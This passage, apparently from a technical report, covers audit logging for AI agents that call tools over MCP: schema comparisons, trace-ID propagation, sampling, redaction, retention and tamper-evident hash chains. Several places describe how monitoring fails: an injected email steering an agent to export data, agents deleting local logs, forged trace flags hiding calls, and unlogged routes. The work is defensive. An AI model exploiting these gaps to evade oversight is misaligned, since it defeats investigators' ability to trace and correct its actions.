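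Microsoft's schema has no dedicated field for a tool's arguments, a trace ID or the result of a permission check. Products can put some of this into free-text fields such as `EventOriginalRequestDetails`, but analysts then have to know how each product writes it. Microsoft also chose not to fix a list of event types, because agents can take so many different actions. That is reasonable for version 0.1.0, but two products may describe the same kind of action differently, so analysts should search by tool name rather than by event type.

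### ISO/IEC 24970 and IETF drafts

ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, is broader than the other proposals. Its stated scope is common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, for use alongside a risk management system. A company will probably still need something like OpenTelemetry's conventions to cover the details of MCP.

The standard is almost published. The ballot on the draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), ran from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* on 5 June that the standard had reached the final-draft stage, and a European list of standards still showed it at that stage in September. DIN, the German standards body, lists it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 in *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which suggests that the committee expected to publish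 it this year. The European edition is due in June 2027. Smith connects the standard and a companion European draft, prEN 18229-1, to the record-keeping rules in Article 12 of the EU AI Act.

Suppliers may also cite Internet-Drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and each one expires after six months unless somebody updates it. A draft on agent audit trails is therefore only a proposal, perhaps by one person. It carries more weight once an IETF working group adopts it, and becomes a standard only if the IETF publishes it as a standards-track document.

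### One export in two formats

OpenTelemetry is designed for engineers, who open a span to find out why an export took four seconds or which step failed. OCSF is designed for security analysts, who need to know who exported the data and whether a rule allowed it, and to compare the export with logins and emails from the same morning.

Suppose that the sales company had been using OpenTelemetry on 13 October, with four fields of its own, when Priya's agent exported the customer list. Slightly simplified, the client's span might look like this:

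```json
{
  "name": "tools/call export_customers",
  "kind": "CLIENT",
  "trace_id": "5b8e1f0c2a7d4936b1c40e9f7a62d835",
  "span_id": "91d3c07be45f28a6",
  "parent_span_id": "2f6a84d19c3b07e5",
  "start_time": "2026-10-13T09:41:10Z",
  "end_time": "2026-10-13T09:41:14Z",
  "attributes": {
    "gen_ai.operation.name": "execute_tool",
    "gen_ai.tool.name": "export_customers",
    "gen_ai.tool.call.arguments": { "region": "all" },
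    "mcp.method.name": "tools/call",
    "mcp.protocol.version": "2026-07-28",
    "jsonrpc.request.id": "83",
    "server.address": "customer-records",
    "salesco.user": "pnair",
    "salesco.decision": "allowed",
    "salesco.policy": "sales-may-export",
    "salesco.prompt_ref": "conv-5521/turn-4"
  }
}
```

The four fields that begin with `salesco` are the company's own and record the person, the result of the permission check, the rule behind that result, and where to find the text that the model received. The arguments appear only because the company opted in.

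The same call as an OCSF event, again simplified:

```json
{
  "class_uid": 6003,
  "class_name": "API Activity",
  "activity_id": 2,
  "activity_name": "Read",
  "type_uid": 600302,
  "time": 1791884470000,
  "severity_id": 1,
  "status_id": 1,
  "metadata": {
    "version": "1.8.0",
    "product": { "name": "span-converter", "vendor_name": "SalesCo" }
  },
  "actor": {
    "user": { "name": "pnair" },
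    "app_name": "sales-assistant",
    "authorizations": [
      { "decision": "allowed", "policy": { "name": "sales-may-export" } }
    ]
  },
  "api": {
    "service": { "name": "customer-records" },
    "operation": "export_customers"
  },
  "src_endpoint": { "name": "PNAIR-LAPTOP" },
  "trace": {
    "uid": "5b8e1f0c2a7d4936b1c40e9f7a62d835",
    "span": { "uid": "91d3c07be45f28a6" }
  },
  "unmapped": {
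    "salesco": {
      "arguments": { "region": "all" },
      "prompt_ref": "conv-5521/turn-4"
    }
  }
}
```

| Fact about the call | OpenTelemetry | OCSF | What happens in conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, tool and server | Standard fields | Standard fields | Survives |
| Trace ID and span ID | Standard fields | `trace` | Survives |
| Agent's name and version | On the span for the whole run | `actor` for the name | Lost unless the converter also reads that span |
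| Person represented | Custom field | `actor.user` | Survives if the converter knows the custom field |
| Permission check | Custom fields | `actor.authorizations` | Survives if the converter knows the custom fields |
| Arguments | Standard field, opt-in | `unmapped` in OWASP's examples | Survives under a custom name |
| Text that prompted the call | Opt-in field on the span for the model request | No standard field used here | Lost without a reference on the tool's span |
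| Parent step, MCP version, request number | Standard fields | None used here | Lost |

The person and the permission check fit OCSF better than OpenTelemetry. OpenTelemetry's general list of attributes includes `user.id`, which a developer could use for Priya. But the agent conventions don't mention it, so another developer might put `svc-crm` there. The company needs to decide which of the two belongs in `user.id` and apply that to every server.

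OpenTelemetry is much the better of the two for recording the text that prompted the call. Its optional `gen_ai.input.messages` field holds the conversation that the host sent to the model, in order, including the results of earlier tool calls. A malicious email that the agent had just read should appear there. But the field is on the span for the model request, so a converter that handles one tool-call span at a time would not receive it. The reference in `salesco.prompt_ref` solves this and keeps the text of Priya's emails out of the SIEM.

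The OCSF event does not record the parent span. If Priya's assistant had passed the job to a helper agent, the parent span would show which agent made the call, while the OCSF event would show only that the call belonged to the same trace. OWASP's example of one agent delegating to another has the same gap, because it includes the trace and span IDs but not the parent span ID.

Implementers can choose whom to record as the actor. This event records Priya as the user and the assistant as her application, whereas OWASP's examples would put the assistant in the user field. A search for `pnair` would find the call in this format but miss it in OWASP's. Naming the person seems better for an investigation, since one search then finds both Priya's own logins and her agent's actions. OWASP's approach makes more sense for an agent that runs on a schedule with no user present.

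AWS reports that OCSF's maintainers have started working with OpenTelemetry's to bring the two standards together. An official mapping from that work would be valuable if it specified where to record the agent and the person. Without one, two companies could convert the same span into events that can't be searched with a single query.

### Vendors' own formats

Gateways and cloud services that already log MCP calls often use their own formats. Teleport sells software that controls access to a company's systems, including MCP servers. Its *MCP Servers Audit Events* includes an example of a refused call in which an agent tried to write to `/etc/passwd`, which lists the accounts on a Linux computer. The event contains the user, the application, the reason "access denied" and the MCP message with the tool's name and arguments. If Teleport keeps the whole message, it also keeps the trace ID that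 the client put in `_meta`.

Teleport's events are a good record of what somebody tried to do. They record less about the outcome, because Teleport lists events for requests but none for responses, so a team couldn't tell from them how many customers an export returned. The `success` field can also mislead. One of Teleport's examples is a failed attempt to end a session that has `success` set to true alongside an error message, so an analyst should search for errors as well as for `success` set to false.

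Google Cloud logs calls to its own MCP servers under a different name for each service. To find calls to its BigQuery database, for example, an analyst searches for records in which `protoPayload.serviceName` is `bigquery.googleapis.com/mcp`. Google turns off logging of data reads and writes by default because these logs can be very large, and customers may have to pay for them. If the sales company kept its customer list in BigQuery and hadn't changed this setting, its Google Cloud logs would not include the 50 reads.

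The same search therefore needs different terms in each system:

| Format | Tool's name | Person or login | Outcome of the permission check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry | `gen_ai.tool.name` | No field in the agent conventions | No field in the agent conventions |
| OCSF, as in the event above | `api.operation` | `actor.user.name` | `actor.authorizations` |
| Microsoft | `ToolName` | `ActorUsername` | No dedicated field |
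| Teleport | `message.params.name` | `user` | `success` and `error` |

Before the company maps Teleport's `user` to `ActorUsername`, it has to find out whether `user` identifies a person or a shared account in its own setup, which is harder than translating the field names. Teleport's examples use `ai-user`, which could be either.

### Which format to use

OpenTelemetry alone is enough if the engineers who run the systems also investigate incidents, or if the security team can search traces directly. Converting the records to another schema would take work and lose detail. Even then, the company should add the person, the permission check and a reference to the prompt, using the same field names on every server.

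OCSF alone makes sense if the company buys its agents and gateways from suppliers that already write OCSF events. The company should ask each supplier for a sample event from a real tool call and check which fields hold the tool's name and the person's identity, because a supplier could claim OCSF support while putting almost everything under `unmapped`.

A company that writes its own MCP servers and whose security team uses OCSF needs to convert its traces to OCSF events. It should convert every tool call, including refused ones, before discarding any traces to save space. It should also keep the original spans for as long as the events, because an investigator may need the parent step or the agent's version. A Sentinel customer can do the same with Microsoft's schema, although that schema has no dedicated field for the permission check.

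### When field names change

OpenTelemetry's "Development" label means that names can still change between versions, and those changes make the records harder to search later. In version 1.37, for example, the project replaced `gen_ai.system`, the field for the model's provider, with `gen_ai.provider.name`.

Suppose twelve teams each run an assistant, with equal traffic, and six have moved to the new name, `gen_ai.provider.name`. A model provider reports a breach, and the security team searches for every agent run that used that provider. A search on the new name finds only half of the runs, with no warning that the rest are missing.

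The transition plan in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* recommends that libraries using version 1.36 or earlier of the conventions keep their old names by default. Developers switch to the new names through a setting, `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN`. This keeps existing dashboards from breaking suddenly, but a company can have both sets of names for as long as one team has not changed the setting.

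A program can translate some renamed fields automatically, because OpenTelemetry marks the old fields in its code with their new names. But version 1.37 also changed how libraries record conversations, from one event per message to three fields that hold the system prompt, the inputs and the outputs. Renaming fields is therefore not enough to search old and new records together, because a company also has to gather the old messages back into conversations.

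This is a good reason to convert to OCSF, which AWS says has kept strict backwards compatibility. The security team's saved searches can then stay the same while OpenTelemetry changes, and only the converter needs updating. But if a library upgrade renames a field that the converter reads, the converter may write thousands of valid events with an empty `api.operation`. To catch this, the company can make one known tool call after each upgrade and check the resulting event. It should also set an alert for any rise in events without a tool name.

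## Collecting, joining and keeping the records

The sales company couldn't match 50 database reads to its 30 salespeople because of choices it had made, mostly without noticing, long before someone stole a customer list. This section covers those choices in the order a team would make them. Losing a log entry causes no immediate failure, so each step also needs a check that would reveal the loss.

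### Step 1: Choose where to record

The team can record calls in the host, at a gateway, in the server, or with endpoint software, the security software that many companies install on their laptops.

| Recording point | Local stdio servers | Third-party remote servers | Calls that bypass the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Yes | Yes, up to the result that came back | Yes |
| Gateway | No | Yes, up to the result that came back | No |
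| Server | Only if its developer wrote logging and the company collects it | Only if the supplier shares its log | Yes |
| Endpoint software | Programs started, files changed and connections opened, usually without the tool's name | A connection to the supplier | A connection |

The host is the best place to start collecting records, because every call passes through it, whichever transport or server the call uses. For example, the host Claude Code can send a company's own log store one event for each permission decision and another for each completed tool call, according to Anthropic's documentation. A refused call produces only the decision event, so a team that collects only results misses refusals.

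The administrator has to turn this export on, and by default it includes little detail. For MCP servers that users add themselves, the decision event gives every tool the same name, `mcp_tool`. The real names and the arguments appear only if the administrator also sets `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS`.

The export can also stop without the company intending it. A developer or a settings file in a code repository can switch off the event stream, so a stranger's code could turn off the record of what the agent does with it. Administrators can prevent both by fixing the destination and the on/off setting in the centrally managed settings. If a script supplies the login for the log store and fails, no events arrive until someone repairs it. In the log store, all of these failures look the same as a developer not using the agent. Administrators can find them by comparing the people whose accounts used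 the model that week, which billing data usually shows, with the people whose hosts sent events.

A gateway is useful for hosts that the company doesn't manage, such as an assistant that an employee installed at home. *Logging and OpenTelemetry*, by the gateway vendor Zuplo, describes log entries that include the route, the server behind it and the user. Entries for requests that fail before the gateway identifies the caller have no user ID. Zuplo's plugin needs separate addresses for traces and logs, so a team that fills in only the trace address gets traces but no log entries.

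A gateway misses any remote server that a developer has added directly to the host. The company can set its own servers to refuse connections that don't come from the gateway, but it needs a network rule to block direct connections to other companies' servers, and that rule stops working when the laptop leaves the office network. Claude Code reports each MCP server it connects to and the transport used, so the team can compare that list with the gateway's list and follow up on the differences.

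Records of network connections are cheap to collect and can corroborate the other logs. Microsoft's *MCP08*, a guide to meeting OWASP's logging advice on Microsoft's Azure cloud, recommends keeping them. They wouldn't include the tool name `export_customers`, but a large upload from the MCP server at 3 a.m. would be suspicious.

The sales company should log activity in both the host and its own customer server, which together cover the request, the call and the query. It should add a gateway if staff use many remote servers or hosts it can't manage.

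### Step 2: Carry a trace ID from the host to the database

A trace ID works only if every party passes it on. The `traceparent` value has four parts: a version number, the trace ID, the ID of the span that sent it, and a pair of characters that include a flag for whether the sender is recording the trace. Each party puts in its own span ID before it sends the value on. With a gateway in place, Priya's export would leave this trail:

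| Party | Trace ID | Its span | Parent span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client in Priya's host | `5b8e…` | `91d3…` | `2f6a…` |
| Gateway, on receipt | `5b8e…` | `c47a…` | `91d3…` |
| Gateway, on forwarding | `5b8e…` | `08f2…` | `c47a…` |
| Customer server | `5b8e…` | `e61b…` | `08f2…` |
| Database, in the query | `5b8e…` | None | `e61b…` |

**The host** starts the trace when Priya sends her request. In Claude Code, tracing is a beta feature that is off by default. When it is on, Claude Code by default sends the trace ID to remote MCP servers only if it also connects directly to Anthropic's API for its model. A company that routes model traffic through its own proxy therefore needs to set `CLAUDE_CODE_PROPAGATE_TRACEPARENT` to keep the trace ID on its tool calls.

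The gateway has to read the trace ID from wherever the host put it. Anthropic's documentation describes a web header, whereas the MCP convention is a field in `_meta`, so a server that looks only in `_meta` would miss the header and start a new trace. A gateway can copy the ID from the header to `_meta`. Zuplo's gateway adds its own trace context to the `_meta` of the message it forwards, and the team should test that it first picks up an ID that arrives in a header. In-house code can also break the trace by using a different field name, such as `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`, an example given in the MCP proposal that settled the convention.

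The server has to read the ID and attach its own span to it. Support depends on the library version. According to Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, version 2 of the official Python package for MCP passes the trace context on natively, while the toolkit has to patch private parts of version 1. Langfuse, the maker of a tracing product, says the client and server produce separate traces by default. Sending both to the same store doesn't join them. The missing link is easy to overlook because each trace looks complete.

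Claude Code doesn't pass its export settings to the MCP servers it starts, so a local server won't export its records unless it has its own settings. Anthropic's documentation describes the trace header only for web requests, so the team should test whether its local servers receive an ID at all.

**The database** usually has no field for a trace ID, but the server can add one to the query as a comment:

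```sql
SELECT * FROM customers
/* traceparent='00-5b8e1f0c2a7d4936b1c40e9f7a62d835-e61b2d9a7f03c854-01' */
```

The server should first check that the value contains only the expected digits, letters and hyphens, since a malicious caller could otherwise supply a value that ends the comment early and adds its own command. The database must also log each statement in full, because reports that group similar queries tend to lose the comments.

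To check the whole chain, the team can take a day's reads by `svc-crm` and calculate the share with a trace ID that also appears in the host's records. If that share drops after a software update, the update is the first thing to check.

#### When a third-party server drops the ID

Suppose Priya's agent also sent the customer file through an outside email service that ignores `traceparent`. The company can't fix that, so the host or gateway, as the last point the company controls, should log the trace ID, the exact times of the request and response, the account used, and any identifier the service returned. Email services usually return a message ID, which the supplier's staff can search for.

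If the service returns nothing useful, it may accept a reference from the customer, as many payment services do. The company's code should generate an ID for that field, because a model might omit it or make one up. Giving each employee a separate account with the service also helps, since the supplier's log will then distinguish Priya from the other 29 salespeople without a trace ID. If none of these options works, the team will have to match records by time, and should agree in the contract how quickly the supplier will hand over its records.

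Kube Agentic Networking, a project for running agents on the Kubernetes platform, proposes using the `baggage` field to carry the ID of the user who delegated authority. This helps inside one company, where the host and the server might otherwise record different names for Priya. An outside supplier would receive her ID with every call, so the gateway should remove `baggage` from requests that leave the company. Even inside the company, `baggage` does not replace the identity in the access token.

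### Step 3: Exempt audit records from sampling

Engineers often keep only a sample of their traces, since healthy requests look much alike. Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Sampling* suggests that most applications start by keeping 10%, although OpenTelemetry's default is to keep everything. At 10%, there is a 90% chance that the trace of any given incident is missing. The usual method uses the trace ID to decide whether to keep or drop a whole trace, so when the host's spans are missing, the server's are too.

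The team may also undercount repeated actions. If the 50 exports belong to 50 separate traces, the team can expect to find about five of them. The chance of finding none is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%, so the team would almost always find some and might well report five exports when there were 50.

Tail sampling decides whether to keep a trace after it has finished, which allows rules such as keeping every trace that contains an error. Priya's export succeeded in four seconds, so that rule wouldn't keep it. The company could add a rule that keeps every trace containing `export_customers`, but OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* warns that tail samplers have to store large amounts of data while they wait and may fall back to simpler methods when they can't keep up. The rule could therefore fail in the busiest hour, when an agent is making hundreds of calls.

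It is safer to write a separate audit record for each call and send it down a path with no sampling. The OpenTelemetry Collector, a program that receives telemetry and passes it on, can separate these records from the rest. Particular Software publishes a worked configuration that sends only the audit records to the SIEM. Engineers can then sample their traces as they please.

Few companies need to sample tool calls. OpenTelemetry advises considering sampling from about 1,000 traces a second and suggests avoiding it at tens of traces a second or fewer. A company whose agents make 200,000 tool calls a day averages 2.3 calls a second.

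The recording flag in `traceparent` can cause losses even when sampling has not been configured on the server. Under OpenTelemetry's default setting, a server follows its caller's decision, so it does not record its span when a client sends the flag as "not recording". The client may be sampling at 10%, or an attacker may be setting the flag to hide its calls. The server should write its audit record regardless of the flag.

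Records can also disappear when the log store is unreachable and the sender's memory fills up. The sender should save records to disk and retry until the store confirms them. Each record needs an ID so that the store can remove duplicates. The company must also decide whether a tool may run when its record cannot be saved. Blocking makes sense for exports and payments. A calendar lookup should probably still run and raise an alert, because if all agents stop whenever the log store restarts, the company will soon turn the blocking rule off.

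A counter kept separately from the log catches most of these failures. The server adds one for every tool call it handles, and the team compares the day's total with the number of audit records.

### Step 4: Decide how much of the payload to keep

The text that investigators need most is also the most likely to contain passwords and personal data. Elastic, a search and monitoring company, gives the example of an MCP test server with a tool called `get-env`, which returns all the settings of the computer it runs on, possibly including access keys. Logging that result in full would copy any keys into a system that perhaps a hundred engineers can search.

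The best argument against detailed logging is that a full log gathers customer records, private emails and working credentials from every connected system into one place and keeps them for months. An attacker who broke into the sales company might find the log more valuable than the customer database. Microsoft's guide therefore recommends logging redacted summaries by default, along with correlation IDs, tool names and the results of permission checks. Zuplo's gateway never writes customers' request bodies to its log entries.

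A company doesn't have to treat every field alike, though, and can choose among four treatments.

| Treatment | What an investigator gets | What a thief of the main log gets | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | Everything | Everything | Arguments of exports, payments and deletions, with secrets removed |
| Redacted text | Whatever the rules left in | The same | Most other calls |
| Keyed hash | Whether a known document matches | Almost nothing without the key | Credentials, large files |
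| Full text in a separate store | Everything, once someone approves | A reference | Emails and documents that the model read |

Investigators never need a working password, but they may need to know which key leaked. A hash, like the digest in Bishop Fox's full log, is enough for that, because they can hash each of the company's keys and look for a match. The hash should be keyed, so that nobody can recompute it without a secret. A plain hash protects long random keys well but is weak for anything guessable. For example, an ordinary computer could hash all one billion possible UK mobile numbers (07 followed by nine digits) in minutes and find which one an entry conceals.

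Hashes also can't be used to search a thousand emails for a malicious sentence, because texts that differ by one character have unrelated hashes.

For personal data, logging identifiers is often enough. The sales company can tell which customers to warn from a list of customer numbers. At 8 bytes each, the numbers for all 40,000 customers take 320 KB, compared with 2.9 MB for the exported file, and they're of little use to a thief who doesn't also have the customer database.

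Redaction can remove too much or too little. A rule that masks all email addresses would also mask the address of a stranger to whom the agent sent a file. A rule that looks for keys in one supplier's format will miss keys in other formats. The team can test for both problems by making a tool call that contains a fake password and a made-up recipient, then checking that the log shows the recipient but not the password.

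#### Storage

Storage costs less than people tend to assume. The figures below are for 200,000 calls a day.

| What the company keeps | Added each day | Held after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 KB for each call | 0.4 GB | 146 GB |
| 60 KB for each call | 12 GB | 4.4 TB |
| 2 KB for each call, and 60 KB more for the riskiest 5% | 1 GB | 365 GB |
| 2 KB for each call for a year, and 60 KB more for 30 days only | 12.4 GB | 506 GB |

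Storing the full 4.4 TB costs about $88 a month at an illustrative $0.02 per GB per month. A SIEM usually charges by the volume of data it takes in. At an illustrative $3 per GB, sending it 12 GB a day would cost about $13,000 a year, while sending only the 2 KB records would cost $438. This is another reason to send the short record to the SIEM and keep the payload elsewhere.

The 60 KB figure is Claude Code's default limit for an item of content, and anything beyond it is cut. The limits for arguments are much tighter, at 512 characters for any single value and about 4,000 for the whole set. The arguments of `export_customers` fit easily, but if an agent emailed a stolen contract as text, the log would hold only its opening lines. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, applies the same limits, so its export cuts long content and arguments even though Niemi, writing for Elastic, describes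 it as including full detail. Unlike Cowork, Claude Code leaves out prompts and arguments unless the company asks for them.

To see what the model had read, the company can have Claude Code save each complete request to the model as a file, without the length limit. The files are saved on the user's machine, so the company has to move them elsewhere promptly. Each request contains the whole conversation so far, so the files also contain repeated text. If a conversation grows by 5 KB at each of 20 requests, the files add up to 1,050 KB for 100 KB of distinct text. Storing each piece of text once, and listing the pieces' hashes in each request's record, removes the repetition.

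The separate store needs tighter rules than the main log. A second person could approve each request to read it, and the store could log every read. It should also encrypt each employee's or customer's material with its own key. When someone is entitled to have their data erased, the company can then destroy that key and leave the rest of the log unchanged.

### Step 5: Set retention and protect the log from the agents

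Records should be kept for longer than it takes to discover an incident. The Medicare and Anthropic incidents stayed undisclosed for between 84 and 120 days. Claude Code deletes conversations stored on a user's machine after 30 days by default, so an ordinary company that relied on those files would have had none left by the time either incident was disclosed.

The company can centrally set a longer period for keeping conversations. Each time Claude Code clears out old files, it can report the period it applied and the number of conversations it deleted. The team should set an alert for any machine that reports a shorter period than the policy requires. A broken settings file may pause deletion altogether, and the report also shows this.

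Those 30 days apply only to the files on the laptop. Model providers hold their own copies for a period that depends on the product and the contract, and a business customer may have negotiated for the provider to keep nothing. The company should get the period in writing for each product it uses and ask whether it could retrieve a conversation, because a provider that stores text to detect abuse may have no means of returning it. It's safest to plan as though the provider's copy won't be available.

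A company can trace a call from end to end only while all the linked records still exist. If the host keeps its records for a year, the server for 90 days and the database for seven days, the company can follow a call from the salesperson to the data for only one week. Separate departments often set these periods, so somebody has to list them together.

It seems reasonable for the sales company to keep the short records for 13 months and the payloads of exports and other risky calls for six months, subject to any legal minimum. Thirteen months allows a comparison with the same month of the previous year. When an incident begins, the first responder should suspend deletion everywhere, including on the laptops.

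#### Keeping the agents away from the log

An agent on Priya's laptop can delete anything she can, so the laptop has to send its records within seconds to a store where its login can add entries but not read, change or delete them. Microsoft recommends storage that prevents changes and deletions for a fixed period, even by administrators, and approval from two people for any deletion or change to the retention period.

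A hash chain makes later changes detectable. Each record's hash covers the record and the hash before it:

```text
h1 = hash(start value, record 1)
h2 = hash(h1, record 2)
h3 = hash(h2, record 3)
```

If somebody alters record 1, h1 and every hash after it no longer match. Removing or reordering records in the middle breaks the chain in the same way. The overhead is small. The version built for *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) writes chained records of about half a kilobyte each, with a median delay of 12.5 to 81.6 millionths of a second, depending on the type of event.

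The chain doesn't prove that a record was true when the program wrote it, or that the program recorded every call. If an agent connects through an unlogged program, the chain stays valid but has no record of the connection. Shah and Kathrotia list this as an open problem, along with attackers who flood the log with events. They also exclude an operator who can rewrite the store, since that person could alter record 1 and recompute all the later hashes. Deleting the newest records would leave the chain valid too.

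Sending the latest hash to a system with different administrators, say every hour, guards against the last two problems. Anyone who then rewrote or shortened the log would have to change that copy too, and only the past hour's records would be exposed. Regularly deleting old records also removes the start of the chain, so the company should save the hash at the point where it cuts. It can delete payloads in a separate store without breaking the chain, which holds only their hashes.

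### Step 6: Run a drill

The only convincing test is to have one colleague set up a harmless incident and another, who wasn't involved, try to explain it from the records alone.

For the sales company, the organiser adds a fictional customer to the database and sends Priya an email containing an instruction to export that customer's record. Priya, who knows about the test, asks her assistant to summarise her inbox. If the assistant ignores the instruction, as it should, she asks for the export herself. The organiser notes whether the email or Priya prompted the export. In the same minute, another salesperson runs an ordinary export. Priya also attempts an export that the rules forbid, so that there is a refusal to look for in the records.

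The investigator starts, as a real team would, with the time of a database read by `svc-crm`. They may search any log but may not ask Priya or the organiser anything. They then answer the eight questions listed earlier, including which agent acted and whether a check allowed the call, and give the record that supports each answer.

| Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Name the person and the exact call | Within 15 minutes, with no wrong name at any point |
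| Answer all eight questions, with a record for each | Within an hour |
| Find the refused attempt and everything else the agent did in that task | All of it |
| Find the text that led to the call | The email itself, or proof that Priya asked |
| Search the main log for the fake password from step 4 | No results |

These marks are a starting point for a company with one server and a few dozen users. The drill should count as failed if the investigator names the wrong salesperson, however quickly they answer. If the investigator writes that the records can't settle a question, the company has failed rather than the investigator, and it now knows which field to add.

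Each drill tests only one path, so later drills should use a local server, an outside supplier, and a call made just inside the retention period. A script can test matching on many more calls by making harmless ones and tracing each from the database back to the host. If all ten calls in a test match, the true match rate could still be as low as 74% (at 95% confidence), because a system that matched only 74% of calls would pass such a test one time in twenty. If all 60 calls in a test match, the lower limit rises to 95%.

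Some drills should start with a fault that happens before any tool call. Shah and Kathrotia planted faults in 120 simulated runs, 20 for each of six kinds, and tested which logs could be used to locate the step that went wrong. Records of tool calls alone were enough in 16.7% of the runs. Their fuller records, which also cover what the host does between calls, were enough in 98.3%, but only in 48.3% without the fields that link each piece of text to its source. The faults are plausible, but Shah and Kathrotia chose ones that their own records were designed to catch, so the gap is probably wider than a company would find in practice.

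The sales company could easily plant one of them. Priya tells her assistant to leave Scottish customers out of anything it sends, continues the conversation until the host replaces the early messages with a summary, and then asks for a mailing list. If the list includes customers in Glasgow, the log of tool calls will show only an ordinary export, so the investigator has to find both the original instruction and the summary that omitted it.

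## Whether common logging should be required, and by whom

The sales company can repair its own logs because it runs the host and the customer server. It cannot repair those of the outside email service through which its agent might have sent the stolen list. The owner of that service decides what to log, what to call the fields and how quickly to answer an investigator. People who want better records disagree about whether the maintainers of MCP, other standards bodies, customers or governments should put pressure on that owner. Some doubt that a common standard is needed.

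### Five answers

One option is to make audit records part of MCP's core, because records are often missing or minimal when nobody has to keep them. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), security guidance from the US National Security Agency, notes that the specification leaves audit requirements to implementers, and that many implementations log nothing or only minimal operational data. Duraphe, a software engineer, makes a similar complaint in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, published on 30 September 2026 on the site of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He credits the July release of MCP with letting companies decide centrally which agents may reach which systems. But permission to connect isn't a record of what the agent then did. He thinks most companies assume they could find that out, until an incident forces them to look.

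Duraphe's article describes MCP as lacking built-in standards for tracing and logging. This slightly understates MCP's support for tracing, since the specification now reserves a field for the trace ID, though using it is optional. A core rule could require every server that claims to follow the specification to use the field, including servers whose developers never consider investigators' needs.

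A logging requirement in MCP would be hard to enforce because the protocol governs messages, and a client can't tell from a message whether the server saved a log entry. The maintainers could partly solve this by requiring fields that a client can check for, such as the call's trace ID and the server's own record number in every result. A server could invent the number and store nothing, but a customer who asked for that record would soon find out. The maintainers' planned conformance tests, which WorkOS's *MCP's 2026 roadmap makes enterprise readiness a top priority* (2026) describes, could check for the fields automatically.

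**Common logging could be an optional extension.** The MCP maintainers leaned this way in March, to keep the basic protocol light. The best evidence for their approach is the access control that Duraphe praises. According to the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues), a statement of AI safety research priorities with a companion report on agents, companies get that control through an MCP extension. WorkOS reports that the mechanism behind it already runs in production. An optional feature can evidently spread when large customers want it. Audit logging may spread more slowly, because access control is useful every working day and logs are useful only when something goes wrong.

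A standard could also come from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) instead of the MCP project. The AAIF has a group working on tracing, matching records across systems, and audit and forensics. A standard from that group could cover agents that act without MCP, which an MCP extension couldn't.

**Some favour using existing standards.** Van Gent took this view of diagnostic messages when he proposed deprecating MCP's Logging feature. The Digital Chamber, a trade association, made building from existing standards the core principle of its April 2026 comments on agent security to the US standards institute NIST, according to Beaudet and Rufrano's summary. The Center for Internet Security's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Companion Guide* (2026) similarly applies the Center's existing list of security controls to MCP.

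Using existing standards spares a company from learning a second system for agents, but general frameworks can be too general. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, found that NIST's AI risk framework and the management standards ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 have no specific controls for monitoring tool calls as they happen. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan all work for companies with products in this area, so they have an interest in finding a gap. But they mapped their new controls onto the same frameworks, which is close to what supporters of existing standards want.

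**Each organisation could choose for itself.** This is how things work now, and the arguments for it are better than the results might suggest. A company knows which of its tools can do harm, and its investigators need consistent logs across their own systems more than logs that match other organisations'. More logging can also make a log harder to use. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that agents' logs can be enormous, repetitive and loosely structured. The weakness of this approach is that an outside supplier's logging choices affect its customers' investigations.

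Regulators should require results and leave the log format open. Two industry coalitions took roughly this position in comments to NIST. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that they want organisations to be able to reconstruct events and assign responsibility, which requires durable logs and a clear distinction between what a person intended and what the agent did. Surapani and colleagues offer a test that a regulator could adopt almost unchanged. It requires every consequential action to be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and remain open to challenge afterwards. In their review of 89 primary sources, they found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions.

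A rule that requires companies to be able to reconstruct events, rather than to use a particular log format, can stay in force when formats change. But it's hard to enforce before an incident, because a company may sincerely believe that it could reconstruct events when it can't. A regulator would have to ask for proof, such as the result of a drill.

### What a common standard would gain

A common log schema lets a company run one query across many servers. A company can already do this by translating every log into its own format, so the gain lies in sharing the translation work. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same 12 outside servers, each with its own log format. If every company writes its own translations, they write 12,000 in total. If each server's author adopts a common schema, the work is done only 12 times. A company that writes all its own servers gains much less, since it can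 agree on field names internally.

The saving depends on authors using the schema in the same way, which the present schemas don't ensure.

The Hugging Face case supports a shared identifier more than a shared schema, because a hostname and an account were enough to connect the two investigations. The victim of an agent usually cannot tell whose agent it was, and cryptographic signatures could help with this. Bengio and colleagues describe how OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests so that the receiving site can check that they came from that agent. If the agent that opened files on the Medicare portal had signed its requests, and the portal had saved the signatures, officials in Canberra could have known whom to contact.

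An agent that has escaped its controls might not sign anything, so an unsigned request proves little. Signatures would help most with agents that misbehave while using their normal software. The NSA suggests signing MCP messages too, with an expiry time and protection against replay. One company could then give another a saved tool call, and the recipient could check it for alterations whatever format the rest of the log used.

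A security team might write a detection rule that raises an alert whenever an agent calls `export_customers` soon after reading an outside email. With common field names, another company could load the rule, but it wouldn't work if that company's tool were called `download_contacts`. For the rule to work at both companies, they would need to agree on a label for tools that export personal data in bulk, which is much more work than agreeing where to put a tool's name.

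Detection rules based on the protocol transfer more easily between servers, because every server has malformed and refused requests. The NSA wants logs to help detect repeated requests, failed authorisation and breaches of role-based permissions. Even these rules need local adjustment, because at 200,000 calls a day, a rule that wrongly flags one call in a thousand produces 200 false alarms. Errico and colleagues also point out that logging may miss attacks that look like legitimate use.

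### What it might cost

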